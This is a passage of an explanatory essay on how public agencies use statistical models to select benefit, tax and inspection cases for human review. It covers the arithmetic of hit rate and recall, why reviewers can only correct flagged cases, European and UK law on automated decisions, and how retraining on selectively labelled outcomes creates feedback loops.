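# Human review of algorithm-selected cases and the feedback loops it creates

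## How a model chooses which cases people examine

Public bodies that pay benefits, collect taxes or enforce safety rules handle more cases than their staff can examine. Many now use a statistical model to choose which ones to examine. The model scores each case by how likely it is to be wrong or fraudulent. The agency sends the highest-scoring cases to an official, who decides what to do about them, and the rest go through unexamined.

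A benefits agency scores claims and has a caseworker review some of them before or after it pays. A regulator or a city scores restaurants, workplaces or buildings and sends inspectors to the ones that look riskiest. A revenue authority scores tax returns and audits a small fraction of them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits well under 1%, according to Money, a personal finance magazine.

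The model scores cases and flags some for an official to examine. The official has the final say over flagged cases and never sees the unflagged ones. The official's findings often go into the data the agency uses to build or evaluate its next model, so the current model's selections can affect future claimants as well as present ones.

### From score to retraining

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published enough about one of its models to show the whole process. The DWP runs Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance, and a model has screened these requests since May 2022. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, sets out the stages. The DWP's transparency record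 *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025) adds some technical detail.

Developers start with past requests whose outcomes the department knows. Each recorded outcome, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", is called a label. A learning algorithm finds which combinations of characteristics were associated with fraud in these requests. When a new request comes in, the model estimates the probability that it is fraudulent.

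Then the agency needs a cut-off. If it has a large stock of existing cases, it can rank them all and work down the list until the staff hours run out. If it has to answer each request as it arrives, as the DWP does with advances, it needs a threshold fixed beforehand, set so that roughly as many cases clear it as the caseworkers can handle. Either way, staffing largely determines how many cases people see. One IRS model scores the returns of corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million. Human classifiers go over its output, and the returns they rate as high-risk reach examiners only as field offices have room for them, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). (TIGTA is the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration.)

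In principle an agency could set the threshold by cost instead. A check pays for itself when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the case is wrong, *L* is the amount an error would lose, and *c* is the cost of the check. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) discusses such decisions in the fraud departments of online businesses. Setting the threshold this way requires scores that match real probabilities and a monetary value for each kind of mistake, including consequences that are hard to price, such as reputational damage. A ranking only requires the scores to put cases in the right order.

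When the model flags a request for an advance, payment stops until a caseworker has looked at the evidence and approved or declined the request. Caseworkers do not see the score or know that the model sent them the case, and the department also sends them some requests from a randomly chosen control group.

A flag is a reason to review a case, and a fraud investigation is a separate, later step. In Targeted Case Review, the DWP's programme for checking existing Universal Credit claims, an agent asks the claimant for evidence, interviews them by telephone, and passes the claim to the counter-fraud team only if the agent suspects fraud. When an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, the department replied that it uses no such model to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The word "directly" matters because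 a caseworker's review can still lead to a fraud investigation.

Finally, the caseworker's decision is recorded and fed back into the algorithm. The DWP retrains its advances model if performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds disparities between groups. A model trained this way has outcomes mainly for cases that an earlier selection sent to a person, which statisticians call selective labels.

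Some systems are not retrained on the outcomes of the cases they select. TIGTA found that the IRS had trained several newer models on current tax returns but not on audit results. These models learn how the lines of a return normally relate to one another and pick out returns that depart from the pattern. TIGTA thought this wasted useful information and recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and refine the models. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

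### The arithmetic of flagged and unflagged cases

Suppose an agency holds 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong, and its staff can examine 1,000. The model flags the 1,000 claims with the highest scores. Caseworkers, who we assume make no mistakes, examine them and find that 300 are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 (agency can observe) | 700 (agency can observe) | 1,000 |
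| Unflagged | 1,700 (agency cannot observe) | 97,300 (agency cannot observe) | 99,000 |

The agency knows that nobody opened 99,000 claims, but not how many of them are wrong, so it does not know that the total number of wrong claims is 2,000.

False positives are the 700 flagged claims that turn out to be right, and false negatives are the 1,700 wrong claims that the model does not flag. The hit rate is the share of examined cases found to be wrong, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. For flagged cases, machine-learning researchers call this precision. The base rate is the share of all cases that are wrong, here 2,000 out of 100,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of all wrong cases that the model flags, here 300 out of 2,000, or 15%. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when errors are rare. This model's accuracy is 97.6%, but a model that flagged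 nothing would reach 98%.

A simple identity connects these rates:

recall = hit rate × (share of cases flagged ÷ base rate)

In the example, recall is 30% × (1% ÷ 2%) = 15%. The agency can get the hit rate and the share flagged from its own files, but it needs another source for the base rate. If the 99,000 unopened claims contained more errors than assumed, recall would be lower, but the hit rate would still be 30%.

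Recall is also limited by the number of claims staff can open, however good the model is. If 2,000 claims are wrong and staff can open only 1,000, even a perfect model would reach only 50% recall. Low recall may therefore result from a small team as much as from a bad model.

Tax authorities tend to quote 100% minus the hit rate. The IRS follows the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax bill as it was, which would be 70% in the example. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, identifies the no-change rate as the main measure for the system that selects most returns claiming refundable credits, which can pay out even to people who owe no tax.

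The 2% base rate is an illustration. Real base rates depend heavily on what counts as wrong. When the DWP tested a random sample of Universal Credit cases for its 2024–25 statistics, it found 24% of them incorrect, counting errors as small as 10p. Overpayments made up 9.7% of Universal Credit spending that year and 8.5% the year after, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Official figures are often shares of spending like these, so they cannot be used directly in the identity above, which counts claims.

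### Why agencies target at all

An agency could check everyone, and the DWP once came close to doing so. Until it introduced the model and other data-driven controls, the department paid a Universal Credit advance only after staff had verified the claimant's circumstances at a face-to-face appointment. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25.

Over the three years to March 2025, the DWP spent about £358 million on 1.15 million Targeted Case Reviews, or roughly £310 each. In the last of those years, an agent completed about one review a day. At £310 per review, checking all 100,000 claims in the example would cost £31 million. Checking 1,000 at random would cost £310,000 and find about 20 wrong claims, at £15,500 each. Checking the 1,000 flagged claims instead would cost the same and find 300, at a little over £1,000 each.

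Reviews also burden people whose claims are correct. A claimant under Targeted Case Review has two weeks to supply evidence, and the department may suspend payment if they miss the deadline. Groups that work with claimants told the National Audit Office that the amount of information requested was a burden, and questioned whether the department needed all of it. In the example, checking every claim would put the holders of 98,000 correct claims through this process, compared with 700 if the department checked only the claims the model selected.

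Using a model to select cases helps only if it does better than chance, which an agency has to measure. For advances, the DWP reports that its model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. The figures are harder to interpret for Targeted Case Review, which had been choosing claims by rules. Its hit rate in 2024–25 was 20%, below the 24% from the random sample. The DWP responds that the reviews look for higher-value errors while the random sample counts anything from 10p, and says in its own equality analysis that targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. The objection is reasonable, but to establish whether targeting does better than random selection, the department would have to apply one definition of "wrong" to both groups.

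The hit rate has also fallen as the programme has grown. It was 32% in 2022–23, when staff completed 25,000 reviews, then 24% on 202,000 reviews, and 20% on 924,000. Some decline is expected, because an agency that hires more reviewers works further down its list. If the staff in the example could review another 500 claims and found 100 of those wrong, the hit rate would fall from 30% to about 27%, while recall would rise from 15% to 20%. The hit rate can therefore fall even as reviewers find more error overall. Working further down the list may not explain the whole decline in Targeted Case Review, however, because the share of Universal Credit spending that was overpaid also fell, from 12.4% to 9.7%, between the second and third years.

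An agency may not want the highest possible hit rate. When the IRS piloted a new model for selecting individual returns, the audits brought in more tax per hour of examination but also ended in "no change" more often. A few large errors can bring in more tax than many small ones, though more people who filed correctly are then audited. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model when TIGTA reported.

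### Machine-learned scores and hand-written rules

Selection by computer is much older than machine learning. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes software that applies a rule officials wrote from software that derives the rule from historical examples. To write a rule, officials choose the attributes they think relevant, divide them into categories, and join them with "and" and "or". A benefits agency might open every claim from a self-employed claimant who has reported no change of income for a year. A machine-learned model instead weights many attributes at once, according to how they correlated with fraud or error in past cases.

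Models appeal to agencies because they can draw finer distinctions than rules and seem to rest on patterns in the world rather than on somebody's judgment. Wang and colleagues are sceptical, pointing out that across a range of tasks, a well-designed formula simple enough to work out by hand is about as accurate as a machine-learned model. They mainly criticise models that predict what a person will do in future, whereas a fraud model usually estimates whether a present claim is wrong, but the point about simple formulas applies to both.

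In practice, agencies mix the two methods or move from one to the other. The IRS first runs returns through the Dependent Database, an automated program that flags signs of noncompliance, and a machine-learning model then scores the flagged returns for risk, according to FedScoop. In December 2024, a British minister told Parliament that the DWP did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to pick claims for Targeted Case Review (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). The following year, the National Audit Office found that the programme used simple business rules. By November 2026, the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for review, with staff still to make every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

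Replacing rules with a model does not remove the blind spot. Rules aimed at undeclared earnings will not flag a claim that is wrong because of undeclared savings, and a model trained on past fraud may well give a low score to a kind of fraud missing from its training cases. Officials can at least read a rule and notice what it leaves out, which is harder with a model that weighs dozens of attributes. But under both methods, nobody reviews the wrong claims that were not selected, so the review results do not show how many there are. The DWP therefore adds some randomly chosen claims to Targeted Case Review to check that no new types of error are arising.

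## What the human reviewer can correct, and what the law counts as a human decision

When an agency uses a model to select cases for review, the official who makes the final decision can clear a case the model wrongly flagged, but can't catch one it wrongly passed over, because that case is never sent to the official. Agencies nonetheless usually point to this official as the safeguard against the model's mistakes.

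### Review works in one direction

In the 100,000-claim example, perfect reviewers clear the 700 correct claims that the model flagged, but leave untouched the 1,700 incorrect claims that it missed. The agency then penalises nobody whose claim is correct, even though only 30% of the model's flags were right. However, 85% of the incorrect claims remain undetected.

Better reviewers hardly change this, because the share of wrong claims that the agency finds is a product of two numbers:

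share found = model's recall × share of flagged wrong claims that reviewers recognise

If reviewers recognise nine in ten of the wrong claims flagged, the agency finds 13.5% of all wrong claims, or 270. If they recognise every one, it finds 15%, or 300. Training, clearer guidance and more time per case all raise the share that reviewers recognise, which cannot exceed 100%. Reviewers also tend to agree with a flag, so they may not clear some of the 700 correct claims that were flagged, but correcting this tendency would not find any of the wrong claims the algorithm missed.

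*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) separates the two factors in a small simulation, though it concerns hospital beds rather than benefits and its auditor was a language model. GPT-4o-mini allocated beds to pairs of patients who differed only in a trait such as nationality, and a separate auditor checked the allocations. When the auditor had unlimited capacity, it reviewed every biased decision and caught 81.6% of them. When it could do only one review per turn, it reviewed 65.6% of the biased decisions and caught 85.7% of those, so its judgment had not got worse. The sample is small (70 biased pairs in all), but the result illustrates why an agency that tests only its reviewers' judgment can miss most of the problem.

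The limit applies to the review of flagged cases, and an agency may have other ways of finding errors. Tip-offs, random checks and complaints from claimants bring in cases the model did not flag, and a reviewer may happen to find a second wrong claim while working on a flagged one. None of these discoveries results from the official having the final say.

Some of the 1,700 missed claims may be underpayments. A model trained to find fraud will seldom rank these highly, because underpayment is not fraud. Suppose 300 of the missed claims are underpaid by £20 a week. Each claimant loses £1,040 a year, and together they lose £312,000. Unlike overpaid claimants, they would have been better off if the model had flagged them, and they can ask for a correction only if they know something is wrong.

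In its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data-protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, told the finance ministry that automated checks should also benefit citizens. Tax and benefits rules are complicated, and an authority has a duty to prepare its decisions carefully. In the regulator's view, an authority may not use automation solely to protect itself from costly mistakes. The system should also pick up signs that people have made an error to their own disadvantage.

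### Selection is a decision

Two people send in similar claims. After the model runs, the agency pays one of them and asks the other for documents. No official has acted on either claim yet, so the difference in treatment comes from the score and the threshold.

A flagged person faces the delay and document requests of a review, and sometimes a visit. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) describes welfare systems in which applicants must prove that they deserve help, submit their finances and medical circumstances to a "forensic" examination, and accept continuous monitoring if they succeed. Tax checks can also widen. A Dutch tax return may be selected because of a single odd deduction, but the official can then check the whole return, and a self-employed person may face a full examination of the books.

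Selection also determines who can be found at fault. An official can penalise someone only after examining the case, so a person who overclaims but gets a low score runs no risk from this process, however the official would have judged the claim. No later stage corrects this, because the official can overrule the model only in flagged cases, and its output is final for the rest.

*Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal paper on profiling in several stages, likewise warns that automation early in a process can rule out certain outcomes even when people are fully involved later, and that a lawyer who concentrates on the last step may overlook the earlier ones. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens agrees that selection is a decision under data-protection law, including for people the system does not select. An agency that uses profiling to mark 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other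 99%, giving them a low-risk profile.

The usual defence of algorithmic selection is that being checked is not a sanction, because a person makes every adverse finding on evidence, and someone whose claim is correct loses a little time at worst. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) report in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* that many Dutch agencies take this view, and that a large share saw no connection between the selection and how an official then treats the case. They sent a questionnaire to 86 public bodies and held group interviews with eleven, but only 36 bodies completed the questionnaire, so the findings are indicative.

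Suppose the agencies are right about that, and officials handle every case they open fairly and without error. Take two groups of 10,000 people. In each group, 5% have broken the rules. The agency checks 20% of group A and 10% of group B, picking people at random within each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 500 | 500 |
| People checked | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders penalised | 100 | 50 |
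| Offenders not checked | 400 | 450 |
| Innocent people checked | 1,900 | 950 |

Group A receives twice as many penalties for the same amount of wrongdoing. If the fine is £500, an offender in group A pays £100 on average and an offender in group B pays £50. The number of penalties is *N* × *q* × *c*, where *N* is the size of the group, *q* is the share who offend and *c* is the share whom the agency checks. When *N* and *q* are equal, the ratio of penalties equals the ratio of checks. The officials treated everyone they saw fairly, so their decisions do not affect this ratio.

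The reply is right that all 150 penalties are deserved, and an offender in group A is guilty regardless of what happens in group B. Unequal checking can also be justified. If people in group A really did offend twice as often, most agencies would want to check them more. But the agency needs evidence of this, and the number of penalties is not evidence, since it doubled when the checks doubled. The hit rate here is 5% in both groups, so the extra checks on group A find no more offenders per check than checks on group B would. The reply is wrong that a person made the decision that matters. Officials determined who was guilty among the people selected for checks, but group A received two-thirds of the penalties because of how those people were selected.

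### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing ..." that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by EU or national law. In each case the person must have suitable safeguards. The article protects individuals, so it doesn't cover a score that sends an inspector to a limited company, though it may cover a score for a self-employed taxpayer.

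Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. A fraud score is profiling, and a hand-written rule can be too. For example, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens regards it as profiling when an agency selects claims above a certain amount because it assumes that large claims are often wrong. An agency that selects the same claims because a different statutory rate applies above that amount is only applying the law to a fact.

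The leading case on where an automated decision begins is SCHUFA (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A poor score almost always led to a refusal, according to *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024) by Pels Rijcken, the law firm that advises the Dutch state. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. Under that argument, companies could have avoided Article 22 of the GDPR by having one firm calculate the score and another sign off on the decision.

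How this applies to a model that only selects cases depends on which decision is meant. When reviewers in the example decide whether a claim is wrong, they reject 70% of the model's flags, so it is hard to say that they draw strongly on its score. The decision to examine a claim is different. The agency follows the model every time, apart from any cases it adds at random or from tip-offs. No person considers whether this particular claimant should be checked, so the agency draws on the score about as strongly as it can.

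Being checked does not change anyone's legal position, so it would have to affect the person significantly in some other way, and most of the legal argument is about whether it does. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks ordinary checks normally do not. Answering questions, supplying documents, waiting longer for an assessment and even undergoing a full examination of one's books are things that anyone who files a return or a claim should expect. A higher chance that mistakes will come to light is also not a significant effect on its own.

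The regulator sets the threshold at effects that are severe, lasting or repeated, such as an unannounced home visit that follows from the selection alone, or the passing of a person's risk label to other authorities. It also says that selection rules can affect people significantly if they leave some groups or individuals with a substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations year after year. Group A in the example above might qualify, depending on how large and how persistent the difference is. So might a taxpayer whom the system selects this year because it selected them last year. The taxpayer's case is plausible, since one of ten selection rules that the finance ministry sent to Pels Rijcken as illustrations was based on corrections in earlier years, past fines and payment behaviour.

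The Dutch courts have sometimes set the bar lower. Ola, a taxi platform, kept a fraud score on its drivers and argued that it was only for internal use. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the score affected drivers significantly, because it determined whether Ola took further steps against them and a bad score amounted to a serious accusation. The court said it made no difference that the drivers who sued had been rated "not suspicious". A score that determines whether somebody takes a closer look is very similar to a benefits flag, though a taxi driver who loses access to the platform also loses an income. Pels Rijcken sees no reason to treat public bodies more leniently than companies here.

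### The SyRI judgment

The best-known ruling on selection by a public body concerns SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which Dutch authorities used to look for benefit, tax and labour-law violations. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. The participating authorities sent personal data to a foundation called the Information Bureau, which replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a secret set of risk indicators. The foundation then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and sent those cases to the social affairs ministry. The ministry examined them further, and the people who remained became the subject of a "risk report".

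Civil-society groups sued the state. They argued that a risk report was an automated decision, and that only removing false positives beforehand was not meaningful human intervention. Their argument concerns the one-directional limit described above, because removing names from a computer-generated list is different from deciding who goes on it. The state replied that an official had to investigate any discrepancy before anyone could make a decision with legal consequences.

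The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that a SyRI risk report had no legal effect but held that it had a significant effect on a person's private life, even if no investigation or penalty followed. The authorities could store a report for two years, use it for up to 20 months, and inform the police and prosecutors on request. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned. The court left open whether SyRI fell under the ban on automated decisions. It struck down the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the system was too opaque for anyone to verify that the intrusion was justified.

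The ruling is therefore weaker authority on Article 22 than its fame suggests. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the court found a significant effect in the sense of Article 22, but Pels Rijcken thinks the wording leaves it unclear whether the court meant Article 22 or Article 8. Much of the effect came from storing and sharing the reports, so an agency that opens a file, finds nothing and deletes the flag could reasonably argue that its case is different.

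### When a person is meaningfully involved

If selection does affect someone significantly, the agency can still stay outside Article 22 by having an official intervene. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the official must do so after the automated decision but before its consequences occur. The official must also be able to judge whether the selection was right in the case at hand, which requires knowing how the selection rule works and how it influences the outcome. In the regulator's view, an official who does not know this cannot intervene meaningfully, even if they examine the file carefully.

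The DWP hides scores and flags from its caseworkers, a sensible precaution that makes it harder for them to defer to the model. Under the Dutch test, however, the same caseworkers would be poorly placed to judge whether the model should have picked the claim. The Dutch regulator has no authority over a British department, but an agency in the EU that copied the British design would have to deal with this conflict. It might do so by having the caseworker decide the claim without seeing the flag and a second official, who knows the rule, review the selection.

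The Dutch advisers disagreed about unflagged cases. When the tax administration's system does not select a return, a computer settles it automatically, and the resulting tax assessment has legal effect. National law allows Dutch authorities to automate such decisions unless they are based on profiling. Pels Rijcken looked at the system as a whole and thought a court would probably find an automated decision with legal effect, because the profiling leads to the automatic assessment. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treated the profiling and the assessment as separate steps. It reasoned that the profiling determines only that nobody will check the return, while the amount follows from the figures that the taxpayer, employer or bank supplied. It therefore concluded that the assessment itself is not based on profiling and that the exemption in national law applies.

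The regulator's solution spares the government from having to legislate for millions of routine assessments, but it works less well for taxpayers who have made mistakes to their own disadvantage. An assessment that matches their return harms them, and a check might have prevented that. The regulator seems to have seen the problem, since it demanded that systems look for such mistakes, but it treated this as a matter of careful administration and did not count not being selected for a check as a significant effect.

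The government told the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, that the norms for automated risk selection were not yet settled. Drouen and colleagues found no sign that the tools described to them breached Article 22, but they did not examine the tools themselves, and some agencies were still working out which tools they had. For older tools in particular, the researchers could not rule out that the tools kept selecting the same people for checks. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), sent by the regulator in August, urged the tax administration to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against the law by 1 December.

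### The UK's 2025 Act

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, had already defined solely automated decisions in much the same way under the old article, in its guidance *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?*

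The bigger change is that the new articles generally allow significant automated decisions, which the old article banned unless an exception applied. The limits are tighter where a decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

When a model only selects cases, the result of the new test depends on which decision is being tested. A person is meaningfully involved when a caseworker weighs the evidence and turns down a claim, so the DWP's statement that a human always decides is a fair description of that step, but no person is involved in choosing which claims to stop. The Act does not specify whether sending a case to an official can be a decision in its own right. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that it can, but it came after the UK left the EU, so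 British courts may consider it but are not bound by it. Ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement is meaningful and which effects are significant.

The effect on the claimant may matter most here. A letter asking for a payslip has little effect, but a flag on a Universal Credit advance stops the payment, and a few days' delay may be serious for a person with no savings. Even if a court found that the decision was automated, the safeguards would help only the people who had been flagged. A claimant who is underpaid but not flagged has little to contest and may never learn that a model scored the claim.

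### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

A selection model that estimates whether a claimant is entitled to money, so that staff can reduce or reclaim it, seems close enough to "evaluating eligibility" to be covered by point 5(a). The neighbouring point on credit scoring expressly excludes the detection of financial fraud, but point 5(a) has no such exception. That makes it harder to argue that benefit fraud models fall outside the list, although the wording leaves room for dispute. An agency could reasonably argue that its model only suggests where an official should look, and the Act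 does exempt some systems that perform merely preparatory tasks. But a listed system can never use that exemption if it profiles individuals, as a fraud-scoring system does.

Systems that select cases for tax audits and business inspections mostly fall outside Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The list has no entry for choosing tax returns to audit, and the Act's preamble says that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as law-enforcement systems. Ranking restaurants for hygiene inspections is not on the list either. Simple selection rules written entirely by officials are generally not AI systems under the Act, although they may well be profiling under the GDPR.

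Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". A reviewer can reverse a flag by clearing the claim, but nobody looks at the low score of an unflagged claim, so nobody has the opportunity to reverse it. An agency could comply more fully by assigning someone to monitor the whole system, including samples of the claims it doesn't flag. The article's general wording supports this broader reading, since it also requires overseers to be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, but it does not explicitly require sampling.

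Article 15(4) addresses feedback loops, but only in high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for future operations. This covers a model that updates itself as caseworkers record their findings. Many public bodies instead freeze a model, use it for a year or so and train a replacement on the results. Read literally, the article does not cover a frozen model, even though its biased outcomes are in the data used to train its successor. One could argue that a system with regular retraining built in does continue to learn, but the preamble describes adaptive systems as ones that change while in use, which favours the narrow reading.

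Article 10 closes part of this gap. It covers every high-risk system trained on data, whether or not the system keeps learning after deployment. Developers must examine the data for possible bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and identify any gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. A training set that records outcomes only for flagged claims has an obvious gap of this kind. Article 10 is therefore likely to matter more to most benefits agencies than the article that mentions feedback loops.

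None of these duties applies yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus package moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits model running today could therefore select claims for more than three years before the duties apply to it, unless it is significantly redesigned after December 2027. Agencies and regulators could also disagree about whether retraining a model on a new batch of outcomes counts as a significant change of design.

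## How investigation results become training labels

Before an agency can train its next model on caseworkers' findings, someone has to turn each finding into a code, decide which codes the model should be trained to detect, and decide what to do about the claims that nobody examined.

### One claim, from suspicion to label

*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) describes each step of this process at Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer that wants to catch money laundering through insurance claims. Fremtind is a private company, but it selects, investigates and records cases much as a benefits agency does.

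One Fremtind customer claimed about $2,000 for a damaged television. He sent an order confirmation instead of a receipt, and it looked cropped, so the claim went to fraud investigators. The retailer confirmed that the purchase was genuine, but it was in the name of a company he was associated with. Fremtind asked for bank records of a transfer from the company to him, but he sent an internal invoice marked as paid. The investigators no longer suspected a forged document, but they could not establish who owned the television. Fremtind reported him to the authorities on suspicion of money laundering.

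The case then needed a code. If Fremtind's investigators dismiss a suspicion, the claim counts as legitimate. If they remain suspicious but lack the evidence to go to the police, the claim is coded as "fraud investigation", and if they have the evidence, as "fraud". A laundering report to the authorities overrides both codes, so the television claim was coded as "laundering".

To train their models, Goldar and colleagues paired each label with 66 characteristics that Fremtind knew as soon as the customer registered the claim, such as the customer's other policies and earlier claims. None of these came from the investigation. The "laundering" label also went to a claim for a sports car worth about $80,000, whose electronic chassis number belonged to a vehicle reported stolen internationally. The evidence was much stronger in that case, but the two training records don't show the difference.

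The developers' last choice is the positive class, the label or group of labels that the model learns to find. Fremtind's records allow several options, and the results depend on which one they pick.

### The claims nobody examined

In the 100,000-claim example, caseworkers produce 1,000 labels and leave 99,000 claims without one. Developers usually either drop the unlabelled claims or count them as "no fraud".

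If the training data leaves out claims that were never investigated, 30% of the training cases are incorrect claims, compared with 2% of all claims. Unless this is corrected for, the model's scores will be far too high when the agency runs it on everyone. Amsterdam had this problem with a model for screening welfare applications, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city trained the model on past investigations, and more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although the old manual process had flagged only about 7% of people. In a live pilot, the model flagged too many applicants.

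A higher threshold would have fixed that fault, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but it cannot fix a bad ranking. If the old model flagged only self-employed claimants, everyone in the training data would be self-employed, and the next model couldn't learn whether self-employment makes an error more likely.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that dropping unlabelled cases from training can push a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. In their deliberately extreme example, every case is positive and 90% of the cases are of one type. The model has a single adjustable number, which can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's. Trained on all the cases, it gives both types a probability of one-half. But the model in use selects only the rare type. Retrained on those cases alone, it raises their score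 as far as it can, and the common type's score falls towards zero, even though those cases are all positive too. Few real models are so rigid, so the example is a poor guide to the usual size of the error.

Counting unexamined claims as "no fraud" keeps the whole population in the data. Fremtind does this with the 99.9% of claims that it settles without an investigation. In the 100,000-claim example, the training set would contain 300 positives and 99,700 negatives, and 1,700 of the negatives would actually be wrong claims. These mislabeled claims would make up under 2% of the negatives, but they would outnumber the wrong claims labeled "wrong" by more than five to one.

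These mistakes also follow the pattern of past checks, because the model now learns a product:

learned score = chance that the agency examined the case × share of examined cases found wrong

In the earlier example, 5% of people in both group A and group B had broken the rules, but the agency checked 20% of group A and 10% of group B. A model that treats unchecked people as innocent learns a risk of 1% for group A and 0.5% for group B, so it ranks A as twice as risky. Dropping the unchecked people from the training data would have given the correct 5% for both, because the agency picked people at random within each group. However, agencies seldom pick at random, and when they don't, dropping unchecked people can also produce misleading estimates.

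### The formal condition

Let *X* stand for the features in a claim's record. *Y* = 1 means the claim is wrong, and *S* = 1 means the agency selected it for examination. The agency knows *X* and *S* for every claim, but it knows *Y* only where *S* = 1.

A model trained on examined claims estimates P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *S*=1), the probability that a claim with these features is wrong, given that the agency chose to examine it. To score new claims, the agency needs P(*Y*=1 | *X*), the probability for any claim with these features. The two are related as follows:

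P(*Y*=1 | *X*) = P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *S*=1) × P(*S*=1 | *X*) + P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *S*=0) × P(*S*=0 | *X*)

The agency can estimate every term on the right from its own files except P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *S*=0), the error rate among claims it did not examine. Without other information, this rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) make the same point about medical tests in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, noting that it is possible that all untested patients have the disease or that none do. In the 100,000-claim example, the files alone are compatible with any base rate from 0.3% to 99.3%.

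A model trained on examined claims gives the right answer for all claims under two conditions:

- **Independence.** Among claims with the same features, selection is unrelated to the outcome, so examined claims are wrong as often as unexamined ones. In symbols, *Y* ⊥ *S* | *X*.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of features has some chance of selection, so P(*S*=1 | *X*) > 0. Otherwise there are no examined claims from which to estimate the rate.

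Economists and statisticians have several names for these assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), for example, uses "conditional missing at random" and "strict overlap" for closely related ones.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, set out the problem for machine learning. They were mainly concerned with how to evaluate a model against human decision-makers when the humans' choices determine which outcomes are observed. Medical statisticians had studied a closely related problem much earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on "verification bias", which arises when only some patients receive the test that settles a diagnosis. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of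 expert consistency*, turned to training. They argued that it is "rarely reasonable" to assume positivity, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled, because the cases people find easiest to dismiss never get a label.

### Tip-offs, hunches and groups nobody checks

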